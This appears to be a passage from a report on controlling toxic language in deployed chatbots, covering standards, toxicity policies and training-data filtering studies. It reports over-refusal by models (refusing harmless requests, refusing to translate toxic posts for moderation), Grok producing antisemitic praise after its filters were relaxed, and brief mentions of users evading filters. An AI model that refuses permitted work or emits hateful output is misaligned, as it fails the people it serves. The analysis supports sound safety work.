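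In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible-AI practices and 33% named the NIST framework. Europe's data-protection law came first, at 60%. These figures are weak evidence of compliance, since a company can be influenced by a standard without holding a certificate or following most of it. The survey also left out China. Over the same year, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, which suggests that many companies were writing their first rules when these documents were the obvious models to copy.

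ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, a technical report published in July 2026, examines whether testers could set different benchmark targets depending on a system's complexity and where people use it. Its introduction compares a simple model that estimates people's income to choose advertisements with a large neural network that estimates it to decide on housing loans. ISO/IEC conclude that suitable targets can differ widely even between deployments of similar systems, and that current frameworks have gaps in their guidance on setting them. The report outlines the options and imposes no requirements.

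An earlier specification, TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems and is due for revision. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of such documents, a similar evaluation guide leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because they depend on the system. Formal standards writers therefore seem to hold a view close to Kensho's, that the right safeguards depend on the application.

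Benchmarks and formal standards are starting to overlap. MLCommons reports that two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. It has also been helping to write 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark and how to assess generative AI, and 42003, on putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. The citations don't oblige anyone to run AILuminate, but they could make it a more common choice.

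### European and American rules

If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has requested and officially listed, EU law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing such standards for the AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but the work fell behind schedule. This is partly why EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

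An ordinary chatbot falls outside these rules. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, and its list covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about returns isn't on the list, though the same model could be if the shop used it to rank job applicants. People who talk to the chatbot must be able to tell that it is an AI system, but that duty doesn't cover how polite it is. Most deployers of chatbots would therefore not have had to follow the harmonised standards even if they had arrived on time.

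The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds cybersecurity and protection against unintended access to systems.

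The White House has said that the companies will set minimum standards for AI oversight by January 31, 2027, and hire an external auditor, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The reported commitments concern the oversight and security of powerful models, and none is a rule about insulting or hateful language. A company could cover toxicity in its internal controls, and an auditor could then check whether it followed its own policy. The signatories are large AI companies, so the accord would affect a shop only indirectly, through the models it buys.

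### China's numerical limits

China's GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no standard exists. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and government bodies.

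It sets limits on both the training data and the model's behaviour. Some are in the main text, and others are in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for Reference":

| What the tester checks | Limit | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a data source that is illegal or "unhealthy" | At most 5% | Main text |
| Model outputs free of the listed risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Training data that passes a manual check | At least 96% | Appendix |
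| Training data that passes an automated check | At least 98% | Appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Appendix |

The standard also includes measures from all four of Kensho's families. Companies must filter all training data, for example with keywords, classifiers or manual spot checks, and must make safety one of the main criteria when they train a model. They must screen what users type and suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters prohibited content. They must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly.

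The limits on refusals are especially useful because they cover both kinds of error. They work like a detection rate of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If a model only just met them and users sent it 10,000 requests, of which 200 should be refused, it would correctly refuse 190 and wrongly refuse 490. It would probably do better on ordinary requests, because the appendix draws its answerable questions from sensitive subjects such as ethnicity, gender, religion and China's political system, which retail customers seldom bring up.

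The 90% limit is less strict than it looks because the appendix gives no separate pass rate for each risk. In a bank of 2,000 test questions with 50 on gender discrimination, a model could fail all 50 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The limit is stricter than it looks in another way, because the standard defines model-generated content as the raw output before any further processing. A company therefore can't reach 90% by adding an output filter, and the figure doesn't measure what users finally see.

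The standard's definition of harmful content is very different from how most Western tools define toxicity. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Another twelve are either commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, or violations of people's rights, such as damage to their reputation or privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for services such as medical information and finance.

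The list differs from AILuminate's even on prejudice. The Chinese standard counts discrimination by occupation as a risk, while AILuminate accepts answers that demean people for their profession, so a model that mocked estate agents could pass AILuminate's test and fail the Chinese one. Neither standard has a category for ordinary rudeness. The insult to the shop's customer might therefore pass the Chinese test too, unless the tester counted it as a danger to his mental health.

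How far companies comply is uncertain. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the document as a recommended standard, but the introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, which gives companies that need to register a strong reason to follow it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

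The standard does set numerical limits and prescribe measures, but Kensho's narrower point still holds, because one country's official document is not a practice that the industry has adopted everywhere. China could set common numbers partly because the state had already fixed the list of harms. Companies elsewhere could copy the percentages without accepting that list, but they would then need their own definitions, and 90% under one definition isn't comparable with 90% under another.

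### Should there be one common standard?

MLCommons argues that common standards would help developers and procurement officers in different countries understand each other, set a minimum that raises the quality of the weakest products, and let small companies use an open benchmark instead of paying for a proprietary one. MLCommons has an interest in the outcome because it promotes itself through such benchmarks, but each of these benefits is plausible.

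Buyers cannot easily compare models on safety because developers, though they test it internally, report few comparable results. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report results on the same few tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding. Its table of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks for seven popular models is mostly empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of them.

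There is also evidence that some companies need a minimum standard. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler soon after its developer, xAI, relaxed its safety filters. A rule against praising genocide would have been easy to agree on, and xAI should have caught the change if it had run almost any hate speech benchmark before the update.

A minimum standard of this kind works best where people agree, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison suggests that benchmark builders agree much less about hate than about fraud. Making one benchmark compulsory would make scores for hate comparable, but it wouldn't settle which benchmark is right, and its mistakes would spread as Perspective's did. A common test may also stop distinguishing good systems from adequate ones. According to Stanford HAI, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety,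 a suite that includes tests for social bias and harassment.

Holding every application to the same toxicity threshold would be worse than giving them all the same test. A service that helps historians study propaganda has to quote hateful speech, while a homework tutor for eight-year-olds needs a strict limit. A single limit would make the historians' tool useless or leave the tutor too permissive. Stanford HAI makes a similar point about fairness, which testers have to measure differently in hiring and in medicine. It considers refusals of unsafe requests and resistance to jailbreaks easier to test the same way everywhere.

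The alternative is to standardise the process by which each company picks and checks its own safeguards. A company can complete every step and still choose a lenient definition or a poor classifier, so a certificate might reassure customers more than it should. For toxicity, though, a common process seems the better choice at present, together with a few shared tests for the clearest cases of hate. Companies would have to agree on how to document their choices and checks, which is much easier than agreeing on what counts as an insult. The standard would also need to require them to publish enough for outsiders to notice a lenient definition.

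A process standard could require a deployer to:

- write down what counts as toxic in its application, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies;
- test the complete application, including its system prompt and guardrails, in every language it supports and over several turns;
- report the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the number of examples behind each;
- record the versions of the model and the classifier, along with the threshold;
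- repeat the tests after any important change to the model, the instructions or the filters;
- give users a way to complain, and name someone who must respond.

Much of this already exists in some form. AILuminate treats a system with new instructions as untested. The Chinese standard requires companies to have a procedure for reassessing safety after important updates, and a channel for complaints with a time limit for handling them. Hartmann and colleagues want the version behind every toxicity score recorded. The reporting requirement would probably meet the most resistance, because a company that publishes its detection rate also reveals how much it misses.

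The cost of testing would have to depend on the application. Testing several languages over long conversations is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of users, but could cost a small shop more than its assistant saves. The Chinese standard matches the number of monitoring staff to the size of the service. A process standard could scale testing in a similar way, so that the shop checks a few hundred typical conversations, while a company with a companion app for teenagers must test many more and pay an outsider to check the results.

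## Defining the application's scope and writing its toxicity policy

The application scope describes an application's purpose, its users, the languages they use, and what they may ask it. The toxicity policy uses that description to set rules for what counts as toxic in the application and what happens when it appears. Kensho's view that the best guardrails depend on scope is of little use until somebody has written down both the scope and the policy. A rule such as "Never comment on a customer's intelligence" is much easier to test than "Be polite to customers" because two people could apply it to the same reply and usually agree.

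### Questions that settle the scope

How much protection users need depends on who they are. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. For example, teasing about a wrong answer may amuse an adult who is learning Spanish but humiliate a nine-year-old who struggles to read. A low threshold and human review of flagged conversations therefore suit an application for children. A tool for a company's own staff can rely more on complaints, since employees know where to report a rude reply. A deployer that can't tell its users apart has to write its policy for the most vulnerable group it expects, so it can't offer adults looser settings.

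The system's purpose matters because people judge the same request differently in different settings. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with a safe context and an unsafe one, including details such as who is asking and why. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001), but the p-value doesn't give the size of the effect, and the researchers had chosen contexts that they expected to produce different judgements. The requests also cover many harms besides rude language.

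Models were less sensitive to context than people. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, a summary of the released data, reports that seven models agreed with the human majority between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches with human judgments in the safe contexts, particularly among commercial models. Newer models may do better, but a guardrail that receives only the message can't use the context. If an application's purpose makes harsh language acceptable, the deployer needs a check that also receives a description of the application.

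Specialised fields add harms that a general tool may not recognise. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. One request in their paper asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misleading investors, but it contains no alarming words. The researchers also trained their own guardrail, ExpGuard, partly on material from these fields. They scored each tool by F1:

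| Tool | F1 on requests (%) | F1 on responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

ExpGuard had an advantage because its training data came from much the same process as the test. The specialist data did seem to help, since ExpGuard's score on requests fell to 85.3% when the researchers trained it without that data. The test is in English, and people with banking experience checked only the finance labels.

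Detoxify is designed to detect rude and hateful language, but the examples in the paper are mostly polite requests for help with fraud or bad practice. Their near-zero scores show that a bank can't use a toxicity classifier as its compliance check, so it should write separate policies for toxicity and compliance. The scores aren't evidence that Detoxify would miss an insult in a bank's chat.

Users who can type freely can type abuse, as Salesforce points out, and they can also ask the model to write it. Accepting free text is therefore a reason to check inputs. A kiosk with four buttons doesn't need an input check, and it doesn't need an output check either if the shop wrote every possible answer in advance. Free text can also arrive indirectly, as when an assistant summarises product reviews written by strangers, even if the user only presses a button.

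The languages and dialects an application serves can rule out a tool immediately. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) reports that safety systems that work well in English break down in Chinese, where people can evade them by spelling words in Roman letters or splitting characters into parts. An English-only classifier or a short word list would be a poor choice for a Chinese-language application.

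New slang is easier to handle if the guardrail is a language model that accepts extra information. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges on 194 English prompts containing terms or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations did not consistently help on prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the models already understood the local expressions. A glossary still takes little effort to add to a policy and is worth including if the users' slang changes quickly.

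Whether output is private or published affects who can catch a mistake. A company that drafts social media posts with a model can have an employee approve each one, because a post can usually wait an hour. Such approval is mostly impractical in a private chat. Private output can still do serious harm, such as when a companion app belittles a lonely user and nobody else sees it. Such an app needs an automatic output check, and someone should read a sample of conversations if the privacy terms permit it.

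The number of requests limits human review further. Reviewing two million replies a day at twenty seconds each would take nearly 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts, so an application of that size has to use automatic checks and have people review only flagged or sampled replies. Even a small error rate would affect many replies, since wrongly blocking 1% of two million acceptable replies a day would block 20,000.

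How long users will wait limits which automatic checks are practical. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, warns that a model that reasons through a written policy may need more time and computing power than an ordinary classifier. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that such a model examines. A voice assistant that must answer at once may have to rely on a small classifier alone, while a service that processes complaints overnight could run the slower model on everything.

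The deployer also has to compare the harm of a toxic answer with the harm of a wrongful block. If the shop's output check blocks a harmless reply about kettles, the customer can follow a link to the returns page instead. The shop might accept ten such blocks to prevent one insult, which favours a strict check. A mental health service should be much more reluctant to block what users type, because someone who describes a violent thought may need an answer urgently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, also counts replies that change the subject as refusals. When both errors could do serious harm, the deployer should rule out silent blocking and favour a quick handover to a trained person.

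Published refusal scores are little help in estimating how refusals affect an application's users. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) observes that researchers usually evaluate refusals only on accuracy, not on how users experience them. The deployer will probably learn more from its users' complaints and abandoned chats.

### Producing, quoting, translating and classifying

A word list treats every appearance of "idiot" the same way. But the model's output is rude to someone only when it calls a customer an idiot, not when it quotes a courier who called her one, translates the courier's message from Polish, or classifies that message as an insult.

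Philosophers make a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle this distinction in replies that challenge hateful claims and often repeat part of them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of these replies as hateful, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9%. In tests on hate and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 4.5% when it had not. Prompts that explained the difference reduced the errors. These models are old, so the rates are only a rough guide to how current models perform.

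Some AI companies already write rules this way. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules allow its models to transform some restricted or sensitive text that a user supplies, even where they may not generate it, but this exception does not cover sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard also uses separate labels for what a text contains and what its author requests. For example, "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam, although the text itself contains none.

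A translator has to keep any insult in the original. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the guidelines behind four collections of translated online posts. All four kept open profanity, using an equivalent in the other language. The paper treats censoring, such as replacing a swear phrase with "made a mistake", as a separate action. A censored translation would mislead a reader who needs to know how angry the writer was.

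A better check compares the translation with its source. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measures "added toxicity", the increase in a classifier's score from the original to the translation, after adjusting for the classifier's bias in each language. In a test covering 207 languages, every system had a flagging rate below 1.5%. The test sentences were not toxic, so this result shows that the systems seldom introduce insults into clean text, but not whether they preserve existing ones. A deployer that needs faithful translations should also flag large falls in toxicity and have a bilingual reader check some of them. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) warns that implicit insults, which are hard to detect automatically, may be lost in translation.

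Filters can be inconsistent even on harmless text. In tests for *MultiSlav* (2025), the sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered a content filter when translated into Czech. The deployer therefore has to test each translation direction.

A moderation tool has to read slurs to classify them, so an ordinary input check in front of it may remove the posts it is supposed to find. A similar problem arises when a system translates posts into English before classifying them. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-tuned models sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, and that a model trained further for translation refused less often in every language tested. The moderation policy should let the tool receive any text it has to classify and restrict its output to a label, a reason and, where necessary, a short quotation.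 If a model refuses to process a post, a person should review it, because counting the refusal as "safe" would hide abuse.

Writing dialogue for a novelist's villain is a harder case because the model does produce toxic text. The exception for fiction has to depend on the target, so that the villain may insult another character but the model may not insult the novelist. The model should also refuse to write a threat to a real neighbour, even if the user calls it dialogue. A classifier that scores the villain's speech without context will often flag it, so the check has to include the request and some of the surrounding scene.

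Clinical notes drafted by a model mix quotations with the model's own wording. If a patient tells a nurse, "Touch me again and I'll break your arm", the exact words may matter for treatment and for the nurse's safety. A filter that softened them to "the patient was upset" would remove a warning. But if the model described the patient as "a nasty drunk" when nobody had said so, it would be adding an insult. Gligorić and colleagues note that people online often leave out quotation marks. A clinic can require its model to use them and to name the speaker, which makes the model's own words easier to check.

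### Writing the policy

OpenAI recommends four parts for a policy that gpt-oss-safeguard will apply: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and examples close to the boundary. The same parts would help a human reviewer. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and says to specify which rule takes priority when two conflict. Early testing suggested that the optimal policy length is 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words.

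Each case also needs an action. "Answer" means the system responds normally. "Rephrase" means it keeps the useful content and removes the insult before anyone sees the reply. "Refuse" means it declines the request and, where possible, offers an acceptable alternative. "Escalate" means a named person or team takes over.

Many ambiguous requests are better answered than refused. *FalseReject* (2025) proposes that a model recognise both the safe and unsafe readings, answer the safe one fully, and explain its concern about the other. Asking users what they want can also help. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 398 harmful-looking requests that had harmless purposes. The models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the message also stated the purpose. Explaining the purpose in follow-up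 messages also helped, but harmfulness scores rose over those conversations. A policy can let users explain their purpose without assuming that every explanation is true.

The shop's policy for its returns assistant might contain these rules:

- It covers everything customers type and every reply the assistant writes, in English and Polish.
- A reply is toxic if it insults, mocks, threatens or demeans anyone, with or without swear words.
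- Summaries for staff may repeat a customer's exact words in quotation marks.
- Threats take priority over every other rule, and hate takes priority over ordinary insults.
- If a reviewer can't decide, the case goes to the head of customer service, who owns the policy and answers within two working days.

It would then give examples:

| Case | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is brief but civil | "As I mentioned, you have thirty days." | Answer |
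| The assistant mocks the customer | "As I mentioned, if you had bothered to read it." | Rephrase |
| The customer swears at the assistant | "Where's my refund, you stupid machine?" | Answer the question about the refund |
| The customer reports abuse | "Your driver called me a fat cow." | Escalate to complaints and keep the quotation |
| The customer requests hateful text | "Write a review saying foreigners like your driver are vermin." | Refuse, and offer to help describe the delivery problem |
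| The customer threatens staff | "I'll be waiting for your driver with a bat." | Escalate immediately to security |

The first two replies differ only in their endings, and without these examples one reviewer might flag both while another flagged neither. The third and fourth customers use insulting words, but blocking either message would make the shop's service worse.

Even a clear policy may not change a model's decisions. Alloula and colleagues gave model judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a harmful subject as unsafe, even neutral information. On the prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new rules required them to change more than 15%. They were also about as accurate with no definition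 as with the standard one, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

Most of the judges could follow a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, so general trouble with instructions doesn't explain the result. When the researchers removed the safety language and asked for category 1 or 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well to the altered definitions, though still imperfectly. A deployer can also try neutral labels. It should test cases where its rules differ from a typical AI company's, because a judge that ignores the policy will look accurate wherever the two agree. Chance and Chang similarly found that, for reclaimed slurs, definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions.

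Models built to apply custom policies can also misapply them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on a test with multiple policies. According to OpenAI's guide, adding policies to one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so a bank may get better results by checking for insults and fraud separately. A traditional classifier doesn't have to interpret a written policy, but the deployer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

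### Common mistakes

Companies often copy a vendor's policy because it is already there. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a filter that is on by default and reviews text one sentence at a time. In a clinic, such a filter might flag a patient's insult as harmful because the previous sentence, not the one under review, identifies the speaker. Published taxonomies also differ, so a copied list may leave out ordinary rudeness. Companies can spot this mistake by comparing complaints with the filter's logs. Customers report insults that the filter passed, while staff can't explain why it blocked harmless messages.

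Copying an existing policy can still be a sensible start. In announcing its *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, OpenAI said that one of developers' biggest challenges is defining policies that capture risks to teenagers and that developers can apply consistently. A small company may do better to adapt a ready-made draft than to write one from scratch, provided it replaces the examples with its own.

A policy with no exceptions tends to repeatedly and wrongly block people who have to quote offensive words, such as clinicians, moderators and customers reporting abuse. These users then find ways around the filter, such as replacing letters with asterisks, which makes the records less accurate. If most overturned blocks come from one task, the policy probably needs an exception for that task, because raising the threshold for everyone would let through more real insults elsewhere.

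When nobody owns the policy, disputed cases stay open and teams settle them differently. Customer service may ask for a looser filter after complaints, and the engineers may change it without telling the people who review conversations. Months later, nobody knows why the shop allows a particular phrase. A named owner must have the authority to approve exceptions, change examples and record the reasons, but doesn't need to read every flagged reply.

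## Choosing a model by its training data and safety training

A deployer that has a policy can judge models against it. Some models are more toxic than others mostly because of their creators' training data and safety training. A deployer can ask about both, but it should give more weight to its own tests of the model than to the answers. Filtering toxic text out of the training data reduces toxicity but has side effects that a description of the filter won't reveal. Safety training can also lose its effect when someone trains the model again.

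### How creators filter training data

The simplest filter is a word list. The creator deletes every document that contains a banned word. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the original version of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, excluded every page with a word from a public list of obscenities. Filtering this way takes little computation, and anyone can read the list to see why a page was removed. But it misses hateful pages that contain no banned words, such as one that calls foreigners vermin, and it also removes scholarly articles on the history of a slur.

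A classifier filter scores each document, and the creator deletes those above a threshold. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored C4 with Perspective API in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Longpre and colleagues used the same tool on C4 and kept only 76% at the much more lenient threshold of 0.5. They started from a version of C4 without the word-list filter, which may explain part of the difference. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how much text a creator removed.

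Likelihood-based filtering uses a language model's own predictions. A model that has just read a racist page will treat a racist sentence as a likely continuation, while the same sentence would be very unlikely after a recipe. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, turned this into a procedure at the AI company Cohere:

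1. Train a model on the unfiltered text.
2. Write trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views to remove.
3. Attach each phrase to the opening of each document, and have the model calculate log p(t | d), the logarithm of the probability of phrase t after document excerpt d.
4. Rank the documents by this score and choose a threshold that removes as much harmful text and as little harmless text as possible.
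5. Delete every document whose highest score for any phrase exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of -4.0, the procedure removed 3.7% of the data. Eleven of the company's staff labelled samples of the documents marked for removal and of the rest. They judged 9.4% of the marked documents harmful, compared with 0.7% of the others. Another 5.9% of the marked documents discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83% were harmless, so the method would discard more than nine acceptable documents for each harmful one. A creator with plenty of text can accept that loss unless the discarded documents are mostly of one kind.

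The method can find hateful pages that contain no banned words, and a creator can write new phrases as rhetoric changes. But it needs a fairly large model, since versions with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not work reliably. It also checks only the opening of each page, so it misses abuse further down.

Deployers often can't find out which of these filters a creator used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Google's report on Gemma mentioned "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming them. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and "not safe for work" content, and includes a promise to detect individual harms in future. A deployer would still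 have to ask whether Beam's filter covered insults or hate.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

Welbl and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest, because they used a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had no training in how to answer people. It is still one of the clearest comparisons of measures against toxicity. They tested training-data filters and an output check, which generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. The table gives the share of RealToxicityPrompts prompts that led to at least one continuation Perspective scored as toxic:

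| Measure | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output check | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The output check did better than the strictest data filter, even though that filter had removed 78% of the documents. The combination did better still. Adding a third measure, which steered the model's internal state away from toxicity as it wrote, left both percentages in the last row unchanged, although the average worst score for toxic prompts fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25.

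Human raters confirmed that the measures reduced toxicity, but they increasingly disagreed with Perspective about whether the remaining text was toxic. With strong measures, most continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. For the most heavily filtered model, 30% of the continuations scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might only have removed more harmless mentions of gay people.

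The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general, about as bad as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50% to 35%. Predictions deteriorated most for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English. Before filtering, the model had predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, so the filter created the gap between them. A shop assistant built on such a model might understand some customers less well than others.

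Later audits found similar problems with other filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages and found that a list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The same list accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs accounted for a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people than of those mentioning transgender people.

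Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so this isn't an error rate for the whole web. Still, the result shows that a model creator should have people read a sample of what its filter removes.

Longpre and colleagues measured how much filtering the training data weakens a model's ability to recognise abuse. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on data filtered at different Perspective thresholds, then trained each one further to identify toxic text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. Average scores on question-answering tests fell by 2.7% under the strictest filter, which removed 39% of the documents, although the smaller amount of data may be partly responsible.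 Models trained with an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, were the best at identifying toxicity. A company choosing a model for moderation should therefore be wary of one whose creator advertises very clean data.

Training on "high-quality" data doesn't guarantee a less toxic model either. Longpre and colleagues also tested a filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Models trained on the filtered text did better on most tasks but produced more toxic text. Books scored high for both quality and toxicity, perhaps because novels contain a lot of swearing and cruelty.

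### Why some toxic text may help

If a creator plans to give a model safety training after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, then minimising its toxicity at the end of pretraining may be a mistake. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

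On RealToxicityPrompts, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100, the model without 4chan posts scored 31 after pretraining, and the one with 10% 4chan posts scored 46. Both models then went through preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones. The score of the model without 4chan posts fell only to 30, while the other model's fell to 13. Training on example replies alone produced a much smaller gap, 28 against 26.

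The researchers suggest that a model that has seen a lot of abusive text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without changing much else. They tested this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 4chan posts, but more of them were highly accurate. The case for adding toxic text is promising but far from settled, because the models were small, Perspective did the scoring, and the preference examples were not specifically about toxicity. Targeted examples might have improved the clean model, trained without 4chan posts, much more. Without further training, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one.

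Creators can also rewrite harmful pages instead of keeping or deleting them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones. The caption of a postcard showing a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then into articles explaining why such requests are wrong. Each model, with 1.7 billion parameters, then had the same safety training followed by some training in mathematics. The researchers measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

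| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral articles | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages gave the worst result. The researchers think the model couldn't respond properly to unsafe text because it had never learned what such text looks like. When they also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages and steered the trained model away from text likely to produce the tag, the rate fell to about 8%. These tests covered requests for harmful help, not rudeness to customers, so they are only indirect evidence that rewriting prevents insults.

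The best training recipe is still uncertain. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same materials but varied when the model first saw them. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models, and training on safe pages alone was again the worst choice. With the tag-avoiding method, starting at the beginning worked better.

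Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, and discusses why the same approach fails for toxicity. A likely reason is that making a pathogen depends on facts found in relatively few documents, while an insult requires only common words and some idea of what hurts people. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge with less damage to other abilities by deleting individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. Deleting slurs this way would keep the rest of the document, but it wouldn't stop a model from insulting a customer in ordinary words.

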